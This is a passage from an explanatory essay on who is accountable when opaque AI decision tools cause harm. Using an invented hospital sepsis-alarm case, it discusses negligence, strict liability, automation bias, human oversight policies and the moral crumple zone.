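# Shifting Accountability from Frontline Users to Deploying Organizations When AI Decisions Are Opaque

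## Who can be held to account for an AI decision

Accountability means having to explain a decision and bear consequences for it, whether in law, in a profession or within an organization. When a doctor misreads a scan or a caseworker wrongly stops a benefit, courts, regulators and employers have familiar ways of deciding who is accountable. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this harder because the person who acts on a system's output often cannot find out why the system produced it, a problem researchers call opacity. Opacity weakens the case for blaming the doctor or caseworker and draws attention to the organization that chose and deployed the system. Lawyers, philosophers and regulators disagree about how far accountability should shift to that organization.

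### The hospital case

In an invented case, a company builds a tool that reads vital signs and blood results from hospital records and gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. The company trained the tool on records from large city hospitals and recommends an alert at a score of 60. A smaller regional hospital buys the tool, and its nurses see the alerts but not the scores. After a month of complaints about false alarms, managers raise the threshold to 70. They also cut the night shift on the surgical ward from three nurses to two, reasoning that the tool now monitors patients between rounds.

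One night a patient recovering from bowel surgery develops sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The score climbs to 64 and stays there. At midnight a nurse thinks the patient looks a little grey, sees no alert, and puts off an extra check. At five the patient is barely responsive. The patient survives with permanent kidney damage.

The nurse is the frontline user, who works with the AI's output or supervises it. The hospital is the deployer, which chooses the system, puts it into use and sets the conditions for using it. The company is the developer, which builds the system.

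| Role | What it decides | What it is in a position to know |
|---|---|---|
| Frontline user (the nurse) | How to respond to one alert, or to the lack of one | How this patient looks tonight, but not the score or the reasons for it |
| Deployer (the hospital) | Whether to buy, where to set the alert threshold, what staff see on screen, how many nurses work the shift | Its own patients and routines, and the tool's record on its wards if it measures that |
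| Developer (the company) | Training data, design, recommended threshold, what to tell buyers | How the tool works in tests and where it is known to fail, but little about each hospital's use of it |

No party in the table knows all the risks. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why the organization that uses an AI system may be unaware of risks built into it. The supplier may know of a risk but not disclose it, usually for commercial reasons. The supplier may have created a risk without noticing. Or the risk may come from the way several parties' choices interact, and appear only in use. The hospital case is mostly of the third kind. The score runs low for patients unlike those in the training data, but this might have done little harm with a threshold of 60 and three nurses on the ward.

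Names for these roles vary between sources, and "operator" is the least consistent. In much writing on ethics and engineering, the operator is whoever runs the machine, which on the ward would mean the nurse. In Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the term covers the developer (which the Act calls the "provider"), the deployer, the importer, the distributor and others in the supply chain. In the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, it can mean a company licensed to run vehicles that have no responsible driver on board. The meaning of "deployer" varies too. The EU Act uses it for the organization that uses a system under its own authority, whereas Reed and colleagues reserve it for firms that adapt a model before the final customer gets it, and call that customer the "user".

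### Four kinds of accountability

Calling someone "responsible" for the patient's injury can mean several things. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, distinguishes causal responsibility (having played a part in the events) from moral responsibility (being a fitting target for blame or praise) and role responsibility (the duties that come with a position). The nurse, the managers and the company's engineers all played a causal part, but that alone doesn't make any of them blameworthy.

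Moral blame is one kind of accountability, and institutions add others. In professional discipline, a regulator decides whether a registered practitioner fell below the standards of the profession. It can issue a warning, impose restrictions or take away the practitioner's license, even if the lapse hurt nobody. Discipline applies to individuals, so a nursing regulator can call a nurse to a hearing but cannot strike off a hospital or a software company. Civil liability is a duty to compensate the person harmed. A regulatory duty is owed to the public and enforced by an authority, which can fine an organization or order it to change its practice, even if nobody has been hurt.

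Professional discipline, compensation and regulatory action can fall on different parties after a single night on the ward. A disciplinary panel might decide that most careful nurses would have done the same and close the case, while a court orders the hospital to pay and a medical-device authority pursues the company for failing to warn buyers about smaller hospitals. Or the hospital could settle with the family without anyone examining the threshold, leaving only the nurse to face a hearing.

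### Knowledge, control and the responsibility gap

People can usually be blamed for a decision only if they knew the relevant facts, or should have known them, and could have acted otherwise. Reed and colleagues, drawing on work by Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, add that the same party must have both knowledge and control at the same time. The nurse controlled the midnight check but did not know that the score was 64. The managers controlled the threshold and could have found out how many sick patients score between 60 and 70.

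Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody who meets these conditions. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the results of using it as the manual directs, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't behave as the manual describes. A machine that keeps learning in use has no fixed behavior for a manual to describe. Neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do after it adapts to its surroundings, so blaming either would be unjust. Matthias called such cases the responsibility gap. One of his examples is a system that detects lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist. An expert who checked every diagnosis could take responsibility for it, but if an expert were available, nobody would need the system. In the interviews behind *No One to Blame* (2026), a researcher in responsible AI raised the same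 worry, asking whether a developer is still accountable for a model that has spent six months learning from new data in production.

The Cambridge chapter argues that responsibility does not require control at the moment of harm. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and hits a cyclist could not control the car at that moment, but knew the risk and chose to drive, and so is answerable for the crash. Likewise, whoever decides to use an autonomous system, knowing the kinds of accident it can cause, takes on responsibility for those accidents even though nobody could predict the particular one. The chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain where the harm itself was unforeseeable.

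This reply seems right for the hospital case, since a missed deterioration is the most foreseeable failure of a deterioration alarm. The chapter's own examples are a military commander and the owner of a self-driving car, people who choose the system as well as use it. On the ward, the nurse uses the tool but did not choose it, so the argument from knowingly taking a risk points to the hospital.

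The ward case is closer to what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which several people are responsible and it is hard to say how much each one is. The chapter illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. Someone had left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the ship's designers had fitted no lights in the captain's cabin. People would still say that someone was to blame. Experiments suggest that they think about AI in a similar way. Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) still held developers causally responsible when they saw the AI itself as the main cause. They also rated the human user as less responsible when a developer was added to the scenario, significantly so when the AI had medium agency. These findings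 concern how people assign blame rather than where it belongs, but they suggest that people judge the frontline user more harshly when nobody mentions the other parties.

### Where opacity comes from, and what a deployer can do about it

The remedy for opacity depends on its source. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources in 2016: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical expertise in the people affected, and the nature of the models.

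Secrecy is the easiest to fix, at least in theory. The company may refuse to disclose which hospitals supplied its training data or how often the tool missed sepsis in tests, but a hospital with bargaining power can insist on those facts before it buys. The deployer creates some of the secrecy itself. The hospital had chosen a display that left scores out, so the nurse did not know that the score had reached 64. The hospital could reverse that choice in an afternoon.

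A deployer can also reduce, but not remove, the opacity that comes from lack of expertise, by training staff and hiring people who can read a validation study. Building on Burrell, Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that even a competent expert may be unable to work through a large model because it has too many parts and connections. Developers may also retrain a system every few weeks or months, so that a new version replaces the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it. Wood and Rebera call this opacity "in practice".

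Opacity "in principle" differs in that no human, including the developer, can understand the system. Training on large datasets determines much of a model's internal structure, and people may be unable to tell which parts of the result came from their instructions and which from patterns in the data. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all such models are opaque in both ways. A contract cannot oblige a company to hand over an explanation it does not have. Asking the system does not help much either. Reed and colleagues warn that a language model will give a plausible account of its reasoning when asked, but that the account need not be true.

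The deployer can still buy a simpler system, since small models and systems built on explicit rules can be transparent, though perhaps less accurate. Or it can give up on explanation and measure behavior instead. Matthias noted that people can study a neural network by feeding it test cases and observing the outputs, even though they cannot read what it has stored. The hospital could have run the tool on last year's patients and counted those who went on to develop sepsis without ever scoring 70. Managers still would not have known why this patient scored 64, but they could have estimated how many sepsis cases the new threshold was likely to miss. Only the hospital was in a position to run such a test on its own records; a single nurse on a night shift could not have done it.

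### Negligence and strict liability

Most claims for compensation after an injury of this kind rest on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, the four elements that a health-law textbook from UWF Pressbooks sets out for medical cases.

There is rarely any doubt that the nurse and the hospital owe the patient a duty of care. Whether a developer does depends more on the product. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed AI in July 2026. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a member of the Taskforce's expert group, the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for careless work, but the developer of a general-purpose model is usually not liable when the harm comes from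 a use that was unforeseeable or that others had not tested enough. The deterioration tool is plainly a narrowly targeted application.

Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of care the law expects of a competent person or organization in the same position. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's reading of the same statement for clinical cases, reports that courts will need expert evidence on what a reasonable professional would have done in that task. Poor understanding of the tool counts against whoever relied on it. A court would ask whether a competent nurse would have gone back to a grey-looking patient without an alert, and whether a competent hospital would have raised the threshold without first checking what the change would miss.

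In American law, causation normally requires proof that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). Opacity makes this harder to prove for some claims than for others. The claim against the hospital does not require anyone to look inside the model. The records show that a threshold of 60 would have triggered an alert, and the patient then has to show that earlier treatment would have saved the kidneys. A claim that the company used the wrong training data is much harder to prove, because someone must show what score a better-trained tool would have given. English courts can sometimes relax the test and ask whether a party materially contributed to the harm, but Whittaker lists opaque decision-making among the questions that the statement leaves most difficult.

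Damage, the last element of negligence, is obvious on a hospital ward, but it can be an obstacle elsewhere because American courts are less willing to hear such claims for purely financial loss.

A patient harmed by an AI tool's error can still lose a claim for compensation. If the nurse relied on the tool reasonably, Clyde & Co note, there was no breach and the claim against the nurse fails. If the hospital and the company also took reasonable care, nobody pays. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, calls this a "liability gap" in a paper summarized by the law firm Wiggin. An expert quoted in the Law Gazette thought the gap more theoretical than real, because in practice someone has always decided to deploy the AI. That decision identifies a defendant but doesn't prove fault, and the same expert accepted that a reasonable deployment can still lead to harm.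 Vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for the wrongs of their staff, doesn't fill the gap either, because it requires a member of staff to have done wrong. Enterprise liability is meant to avoid that requirement by placing the cost on the organization as a whole.

Strict liability, used mainly for defective products, does not depend on fault, so a seller can be liable however careful it was. Under the American rules described in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2019), the injured person must show that a commercial seller sold a product that was defective at the time of sale and that the defect caused an injury. One justification is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the person it injures.

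Whether software counts as a product under liability law depends on the country. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that strict product liability in England covers AI built into a physical machine, but generally not software alone. The Law Commission plans to review that limit. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the directive's start date one day earlier, so it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

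Strict product liability would help the patient in a claim against the company if the tool was defective when the hospital bought it, but it would do little about the hospital's own choices. If the tool works as described, but the hospital raised its threshold from 60 to 70 and used it on a ward that was one nurse short, the tool may have no defect. The patient would then still have to prove that the hospital was negligent.

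## What a frontline user can still check when the system is opaque

In the hospital case, a nurse who could see the score of 64 might well have gone back to the patient. But the nurse could not have found out why the tool gave 64 rather than 75, or whether it scored similar patients too low. How much blame a user deserves depends on what the user could have checked, and opacity makes some checks impossible.

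### What opacity takes away

When a colleague gives a diagnosis, a doctor can ask for the reasons and test them. If a radiologist thinks a lump is cancer because its edge is ragged, the doctor can look at the edge. An opaque tool that labels the same lump high-risk gives only its conclusion, so the doctor can only compare that with a conclusion reached without the tool.

That comparison helps little when the two disagree. Hospitals buy such tools partly because they detect patterns that people miss, so a surprising answer could be a valuable finding or a mistake. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) contrasts two kinds of system. A car's vision software is built to do what people already do, and anyone watching can tell when it mistakes a dog for a bus. Most decision aids are meant to do more than people can. If such a tool reports a rare disease that the doctor had not considered,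 the doctor has no principled basis for believing or rejecting it. Waiting does not always help either. A wrong diagnosis often comes to light only through the harm it causes, and a wrong choice of treatment may never come to light, because nobody can see how the same patient would have done on a different drug.

A single user sees too few cases to learn from experience when to distrust the tool. If a tool's error rate rises from 2% to 4% after a hospital replaces its scanners, a clinician who uses it on 50 patients a year would expect two errors a year instead of one. Chance can easily hide that difference. The clinician would still see two or more errors in about a quarter of years at the old rate, and one or none in about 40% of years at the new rate. These figures assume that the clinician hears about every error, which is unlikely when patients go home or move to another hospital.

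A hospital that uses the same tool on 20,000 patients a year can expect 400 errors at the old rate and 800 at the new one. Chance alone would rarely push the count above 440 at the old rate. The hospital would not need a full year of data, since the tool should make about 20 errors on the first 1,000 patients at the old rate and 40 at the new one. But unless the hospital records what each patient turned out to have and compares that with the tool's output, its managers can't detect the change any better than the clinician can.

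### Why malpractice law favors using AI as confirmation

Malpractice law gives doctors a further reason to be wary of surprising advice. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen set out this incentive under current American law in a table of eight scenarios. In each, an AI tool recommends one of two drugs for a patient with chronic migraine, and the doctor follows or rejects the recommendation. The standard treatment is a drug they call Oldrug. Newdrug, a cancer medicine, might work much better but can have severe side effects. For simplicity, they assume that the right drug heals the patient and the wrong one causes injury.

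| Scenario | AI recommends | Right drug for this patient | Doctor prescribes | Result | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oldrug | Oldrug | Oldrug | Healed | No |
| 2 | Oldrug | Oldrug | Newdrug | Injured | Yes |
| 3 | Oldrug | Newdrug | Oldrug | Injured | No |
| 4 | Oldrug | Newdrug | Newdrug | Healed | No |
| 5 | Newdrug | Newdrug | Newdrug | Healed | No |
| 6 | Newdrug | Newdrug | Oldrug | Injured | No |
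| 7 | Newdrug | Oldrug | Newdrug | Injured | Yes |
| 8 | Newdrug | Oldrug | Oldrug | Healed | No |

The doctor is liable for any injury Newdrug causes but never for one caused by Oldrug, because Oldrug is the standard of care. The AI's advice doesn't change this. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits should therefore always prescribe Oldrug and use the tool only to confirm that choice. This protects patients when the tool wrongly recommends Newdrug, but it wastes the tool's advice in scenario 6, where Newdrug would have healed the patient.

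The law could change on scenarios 6 and 7. Once the profession accepts following AI advice as proper practice, a doctor who gives Newdrug on that advice will have a defense. Mock-jury studies suggest that lay people already tend to accept following AI advice. Rejecting the advice will probably stay safe from liability for longer, because American courts usually protect doctors who keep to a practice that a respectable minority of the profession still follows.

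Under English law, a doctor may rely on a responsible body of medical opinion only if that opinion has a logical basis, so a court can reject an outdated consensus (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). Berz nonetheless argues that a tool's better average performance does not by itself oblige a doctor to follow it, since the doctor's duty depends on what a person could reasonably understand and act on at the time.

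The migraine table fits a choice between two drugs better than it fits the ward alarm. In the ward case, the tool wrongly stayed silent, so the nurse had no recommendation to accept or reject.

### Selbst's argument about negligence

In the migraine example, a standard of care exists apart from the AI, and a court can measure the doctor against it. Selbst considers disputes over how the user handled the tool itself. Negligence makes sense only if some level of care would have prevented the harm. If the user cannot tell which outputs are wrong, taking more care over any one output will not prevent the harm.

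Selbst accepts that harm from AI errors is foreseeable in the ordinary legal sense, since anyone can foresee that a diagnostic tool will sometimes misdiagnose and that patients will suffer. But the user cannot foresee which recommendation will be wrong. A court could hold users liable for every such error, which would amount to strict liability, or for none, which would leave the injured without compensation. Selbst thinks courts are unlikely to choose strict liability, so he expects injured people to regularly lose their cases.

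Whether it is reasonable to rely on the tool then depends on the earlier decision to use it. Selbst argues that if that decision was sound, a court cannot later call the user unreasonable for missing an error that no human could detect. In most hospitals, managers make that decision before a nurse or junior doctor sees any output. Selbst's article is about users, but its argument gives injured patients a reason to examine what the managers knew when they bought the tool.

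People can detect some errors when developers build a readable model. Selbst describes a pneumonia risk model that rated patients with asthma as safer than others. Its designers could see this and recognize it as medical nonsense. Asthma patients had done well in the data because they sought help early and received emergency treatment. If the model had instead linked pneumonia to skin cancer, doctors would not have known how to interpret it. Users can also improve with practice. Selbst cites research at Duke's hospitals, where clinicians developed new intuitions about a sepsis tool as they used it.

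A more recent article, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues against treating harm from an AI agent as unforeseeable merely because the chain of events was novel or obscure. It is about developers who make that excuse, so it does little to weaken Selbst's argument about users.

Limited attention also restricts what users can check. Selbst notes that people are bad at watching an automated process for long periods and then taking over at short notice, and that doctors who receive too many false warnings begin to ignore all warnings. Selbst finds it defensible for the law either to demand unusual vigilance or to require only what an average person can manage. The first would discourage people from using the technology, and the second would leave more injuries uncompensated.

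### How often people catch wrong advice

Selbst is mainly concerned with errors that users cannot detect. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and research on it examines how often users miss errors they could detect.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an influential early experiment on AI advice by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten ratings correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment shows that expertise gives only partial protection against wrong advice.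 It cannot show how often wrong advice misleads radiologists in practice, because almost a third of the later ratings were wrong.

Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o if they wished; about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group with access to error-free suggestions averaged 84.9%, while the group whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. No group worked without AI, so part of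 the gap may reflect the lack of good advice rather than the effect of bad advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without an AI assistant's suggestions on screen. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant displayed its suggestions in some consultations and ran unseen in the background in the rest. The doctors' three best guesses included the right diagnosis 74.6% of the time when they could see the suggestions and 62.3% of the time when they could not.

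When the assistant was wrong, 55.8% of diagnoses by doctors who could see its suggestion repeated its mistake, compared with 38.8% by doctors who could not. The study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of this difference, and the paper's affiliations include the company that makes the assistant. Some cases lead doctors to the same wrong diagnosis even when they can't see the suggestion, so an experiment that counted only the doctors who agreed with a wrong suggestion would overstate the assistant's influence.

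Accepting AI advice is often right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, published in October 2026, clinicians judged ear images before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Their first opinion differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they accepted the AI's answer in 79.2% of those disagreements. Their final diagnosis was right 95.9% of the time when they accepted it, compared with 31.7% when they rejected it. Across all assessments, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's answer and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. General advice to be more skeptical would probably have harmed these clinicians' patients. The clinicians needed to know which recommendations to doubt, and even otology professors were right only 42.3% of the time when they rejected the AI's answer.

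Junior staff seem most likely to be misled by incorrect AI advice. In a breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the right next step in 84.0% of readings when the AI's estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong. Wrong estimates reduced diagnostic accuracy among trainees in their early years, but not among advanced trainees. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* and found two in which experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice. A hospital has some control over this risk because it decides which staff work with a tool and whether a senior colleague is available.

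### Whether explanations help

Many developers now attach an explanation to each output, for example by highlighting the part of a scan that most affected the result. These explanations don't necessarily help users spot errors, which suggests that opacity may not be the whole problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an early test from 2021, in which Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Teams did no better with explanations than with just the AI's answer and its stated confidence.

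Later results are mixed. Jackson and colleagues found 13 medical studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations were most harmful when the AI was wrong, because they led clinicians to accept its mistakes. In two others, explanations of wrong advice had the desired effect of lowering clinicians' trust. Another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, singles out an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding highlighted images raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

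Lay people may benefit more from explanations. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, asked 4,302 online workers to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. The task also matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies. In one task, people given written explanations recovered from AI errors least often, though the difference could have been due to chance. In another, explanations produced the highest recovery rate.

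Explanations may help when users can check them against something they already know, as with asthma and pneumonia. The 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* supports this idea, reporting that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. If so, explanations help least with the errors that Selbst worries about.

Changing how people work with the AI may help more than explaining its answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 difficult questions, 76 of which the AI got wrong. Showing people the AI's answers helped them when the AI was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. This difference disappeared when researchers instead gave people smaller parts of the problem to solve, without showing them the AI's answers. A hospital would have to make this kind of change, because a nurse cannot reorganize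 work this way alone.

### Human oversight as a policy

Many laws and workplace policies respond to opacity by requiring a person to review the output. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes this as regulators' instinctive response. In 2022, Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argued that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. On this view, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before putting it into use. Walter (2023), writing about the EU's proposed AI rules, similarly recommended testing human oversight and not relying on it where the tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

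Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission have since run such a test. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes their experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. One group worked alone, another had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favored men. The professionals were equally likely to follow either model. They did so in 55% of cases, according to a conference summary by the same team. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

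Opacity does not explain this result, because the researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected the recommendation. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to overrule the AI. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, so an employer who chose it would have reduced gender bias where reviewers of the generic model did not.

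### The case for keeping users accountable

A reviewer who misses many errors may still catch some that matter. Wood and Rebera imagine a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard sees no weapon in the footage and does not act on the alert. They argue that practical judgment lets people respond to features of a situation that nobody could have listed in advance, but they accept that a person may lack the time, understanding or concentration to step in.

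Users also have information that the system lacks. The deterioration tool used vital signs and blood results but had no input for the patient's grey face. A caseworker may know that a claimant missed an appointment because of a funeral, even if the agency's database records only the absence. Such knowledge is just as useful when the system is opaque, because users don't need to understand the model to apply it.

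Excusing users too readily could make them careless. Selbst starts from the view that people who use AI should still owe a duty of reasonable care, and warns that a complete move to product liability would let professionals avoid that duty by buying more advanced equipment. Users may also lose the skills they need to check the AI, such as reading a scan unaided. In August 2026 Medical Economics reported that heavy use of AI may erode doctors' abilities, and that researchers had already documented this among endoscopists who worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy.

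However, the endoscopists lost skill because they used AI, not because they were relieved of liability. Regular practice without the tool might have preserved their skill, but the threat of lawsuits might not have. The same article notes that people often override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, and that highly trained experts do so most. Greater fear of liability could strengthen that habit and deprive patients of the benefit of good advice.

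### Duties that remain fair to ask of a user

These arguments justify duties that a user can carry out without understanding the model. The most obvious is to keep observing the patient or claimant and to act on signs that the tool does not take into account. The lack of an alert gave the nurse a reason to worry less about the grey-looking patient, but not enough reason to disregard how the patient looked. A fair judgment of the nurse would also consider that the ward had only two nurses.

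Users should also reject output that any competent colleague would recognize as wrong, such as a dose ten times the normal maximum. This is consistent with Selbst's theory, since reasonable care still requires a person to stop obvious errors. Users should use the tool only for the purposes and patients the organization has approved, and learn the limits the organization has explained.

Berz's proposal suggests that this duty should stop short of requiring doctors to validate the tool themselves. Berz separates the information an institution needs before adopting a tool from the information a doctor needs to interpret a particular output. Doctors have a duty to use or rely on AI only where the institution has endorsed it and both kinds of information are available. They remain responsible for the bedside decision, but those who design and approve the tool share responsibility for justifying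 its use.

There is little evidence for requiring users to reach their own conclusion before looking at the AI's. Jackson and colleagues found only one study that compared the two orders, and clinicians in it performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Hospitals could test both orders with their own staff before making either one a rule that might later be used to decide who was at fault.

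Finally, users can record what they did and report suspected errors. Berz notes that English courts already expect clinicians to explain departures from established protocol. A short note explaining why a user overruled the AI, or followed it despite doubts, would serve the same purpose. Organizations also have a duty to keep records, and Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information under its control.

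Reporting an error is useful even when the user cannot tell whether it is part of a pattern. A clinician with 50 cases learns little from one error by the tool, but a hospital can combine the report with hundreds of others and discover that the tool's error rate has doubled. Staff therefore need a quick way to report errors during a shift, and the hospital needs someone whose job is to count them.

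## Why blame still falls on the frontline user

Although opacity limits what frontline users can check, people still tend to blame them first. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a survey in Romania, asked who is responsible when an AI-assisted diagnosis is wrong. Respondents most often named the clinician (77.4%), followed by the developer (49.5%), while only 28.3% named the healthcare institution. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Texas at Austin wrote in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 that people consistently see physicians as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators.

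### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person at the controls to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish notes that this can happen by accident or by design.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no gauge that showed the water level directly. The operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles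 Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

Sometimes the manufacturer takes the blame instead, as happened with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. In the 1980s, a software error caused it to give patients massive overdoses. The screen showed that no dose had been delivered, so technicians gave another. Elish points out that the public heard about the overdoses only after months of inquiry had traced the fault, and that the machine had plainly failed to do what its makers intended. The automated system at Three Mile Island, by contrast, had worked as designed, but the design was poor.

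Many AI errors are more like Three Mile Island in this respect. In the hospital case, the deterioration tool had not malfunctioned, so anyone looking for a broken part would find none and might blame the nurse.

### How blame reaches the nearest person

The frontline user is easy to see. The patient's family would have met the nurse, but probably not the managers who raised the threshold or the engineers who chose the training data. An inquiry that works backward from the injury reaches the midnight check before it reaches the meeting about false alarms.

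The records also name the user. A nurse initials a chart and a radiologist signs a report, but nobody signs anything when an alert fails to appear. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* expected to be liable for following harmful AI advice "because I am the clinician of record". Sometimes the AI's output also becomes evidence. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on stored images, where a patient's lawyer could later compare them with the signed report.

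Formal power to override a system makes users look more in control than they are. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority over its operation, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. Elish discusses this rule alongside the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two junior pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated flight suddenly had to fly by hand. One pulled the nose up when it needed to go down, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them, but those on this plane had not yet been replaced. American news reports led with the pilots' mistakes.

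Certification rules can have the same effect. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover still goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

An instruction to "use your judgment" does something similar in a hospital. It sounds like respect for professional skill, and developers' license terms often leave the final decision to the doctor in the same spirit. But it tells the doctor nothing about when to trust the tool, and after an injury it allows the hospital to say that the doctor should have decided differently. One Shenzhen hospital, described in *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine*, has set out in writing who bears liability:

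- A clinician is liable for harm that results from overriding a correct AI recommendation or skipping the required verification.
- The developers are liable for harm caused by a proven design flaw, insufficient training data or a known error that they failed to correct.
- The hospital is responsible for proper deployment, staff training and audit logs.

Under this policy, a clinician who had good reasons for overriding the AI could still be liable if its recommendation later proves correct. Proof that the AI was right is enough for a claim against the clinician, while a claim against the developers requires proof of a flaw inside a model that may be opaque even to them.

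The JAMA Health Forum article calls the physician's position "no-win", according to Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* Physicians have to rely on tools they may not fully understand, yet they remain accountable for the results. Christopher Myers, one of the researchers, compared this to asking pilots to design their aircraft while flying them. The article recommends that healthcare organizations give physicians training and feedback on when to trust the AI, and that lawmakers clarify who is responsible for its errors.

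### Mock juries and the doctor who follows the AI

In the migraine example, legal scholars predicted that doctors could avoid liability by giving the standard treatment whatever the AI recommended. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested whether potential jurors would agree. A total of 2,060 American adults completed the online study in March 2020. The researchers analyzed 1,356 responses and excluded the rest, mostly because participants had failed comprehension checks.

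Each participant read one version of a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI tool recommended either a standard dose of chemotherapy or a dose five times as high, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

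Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

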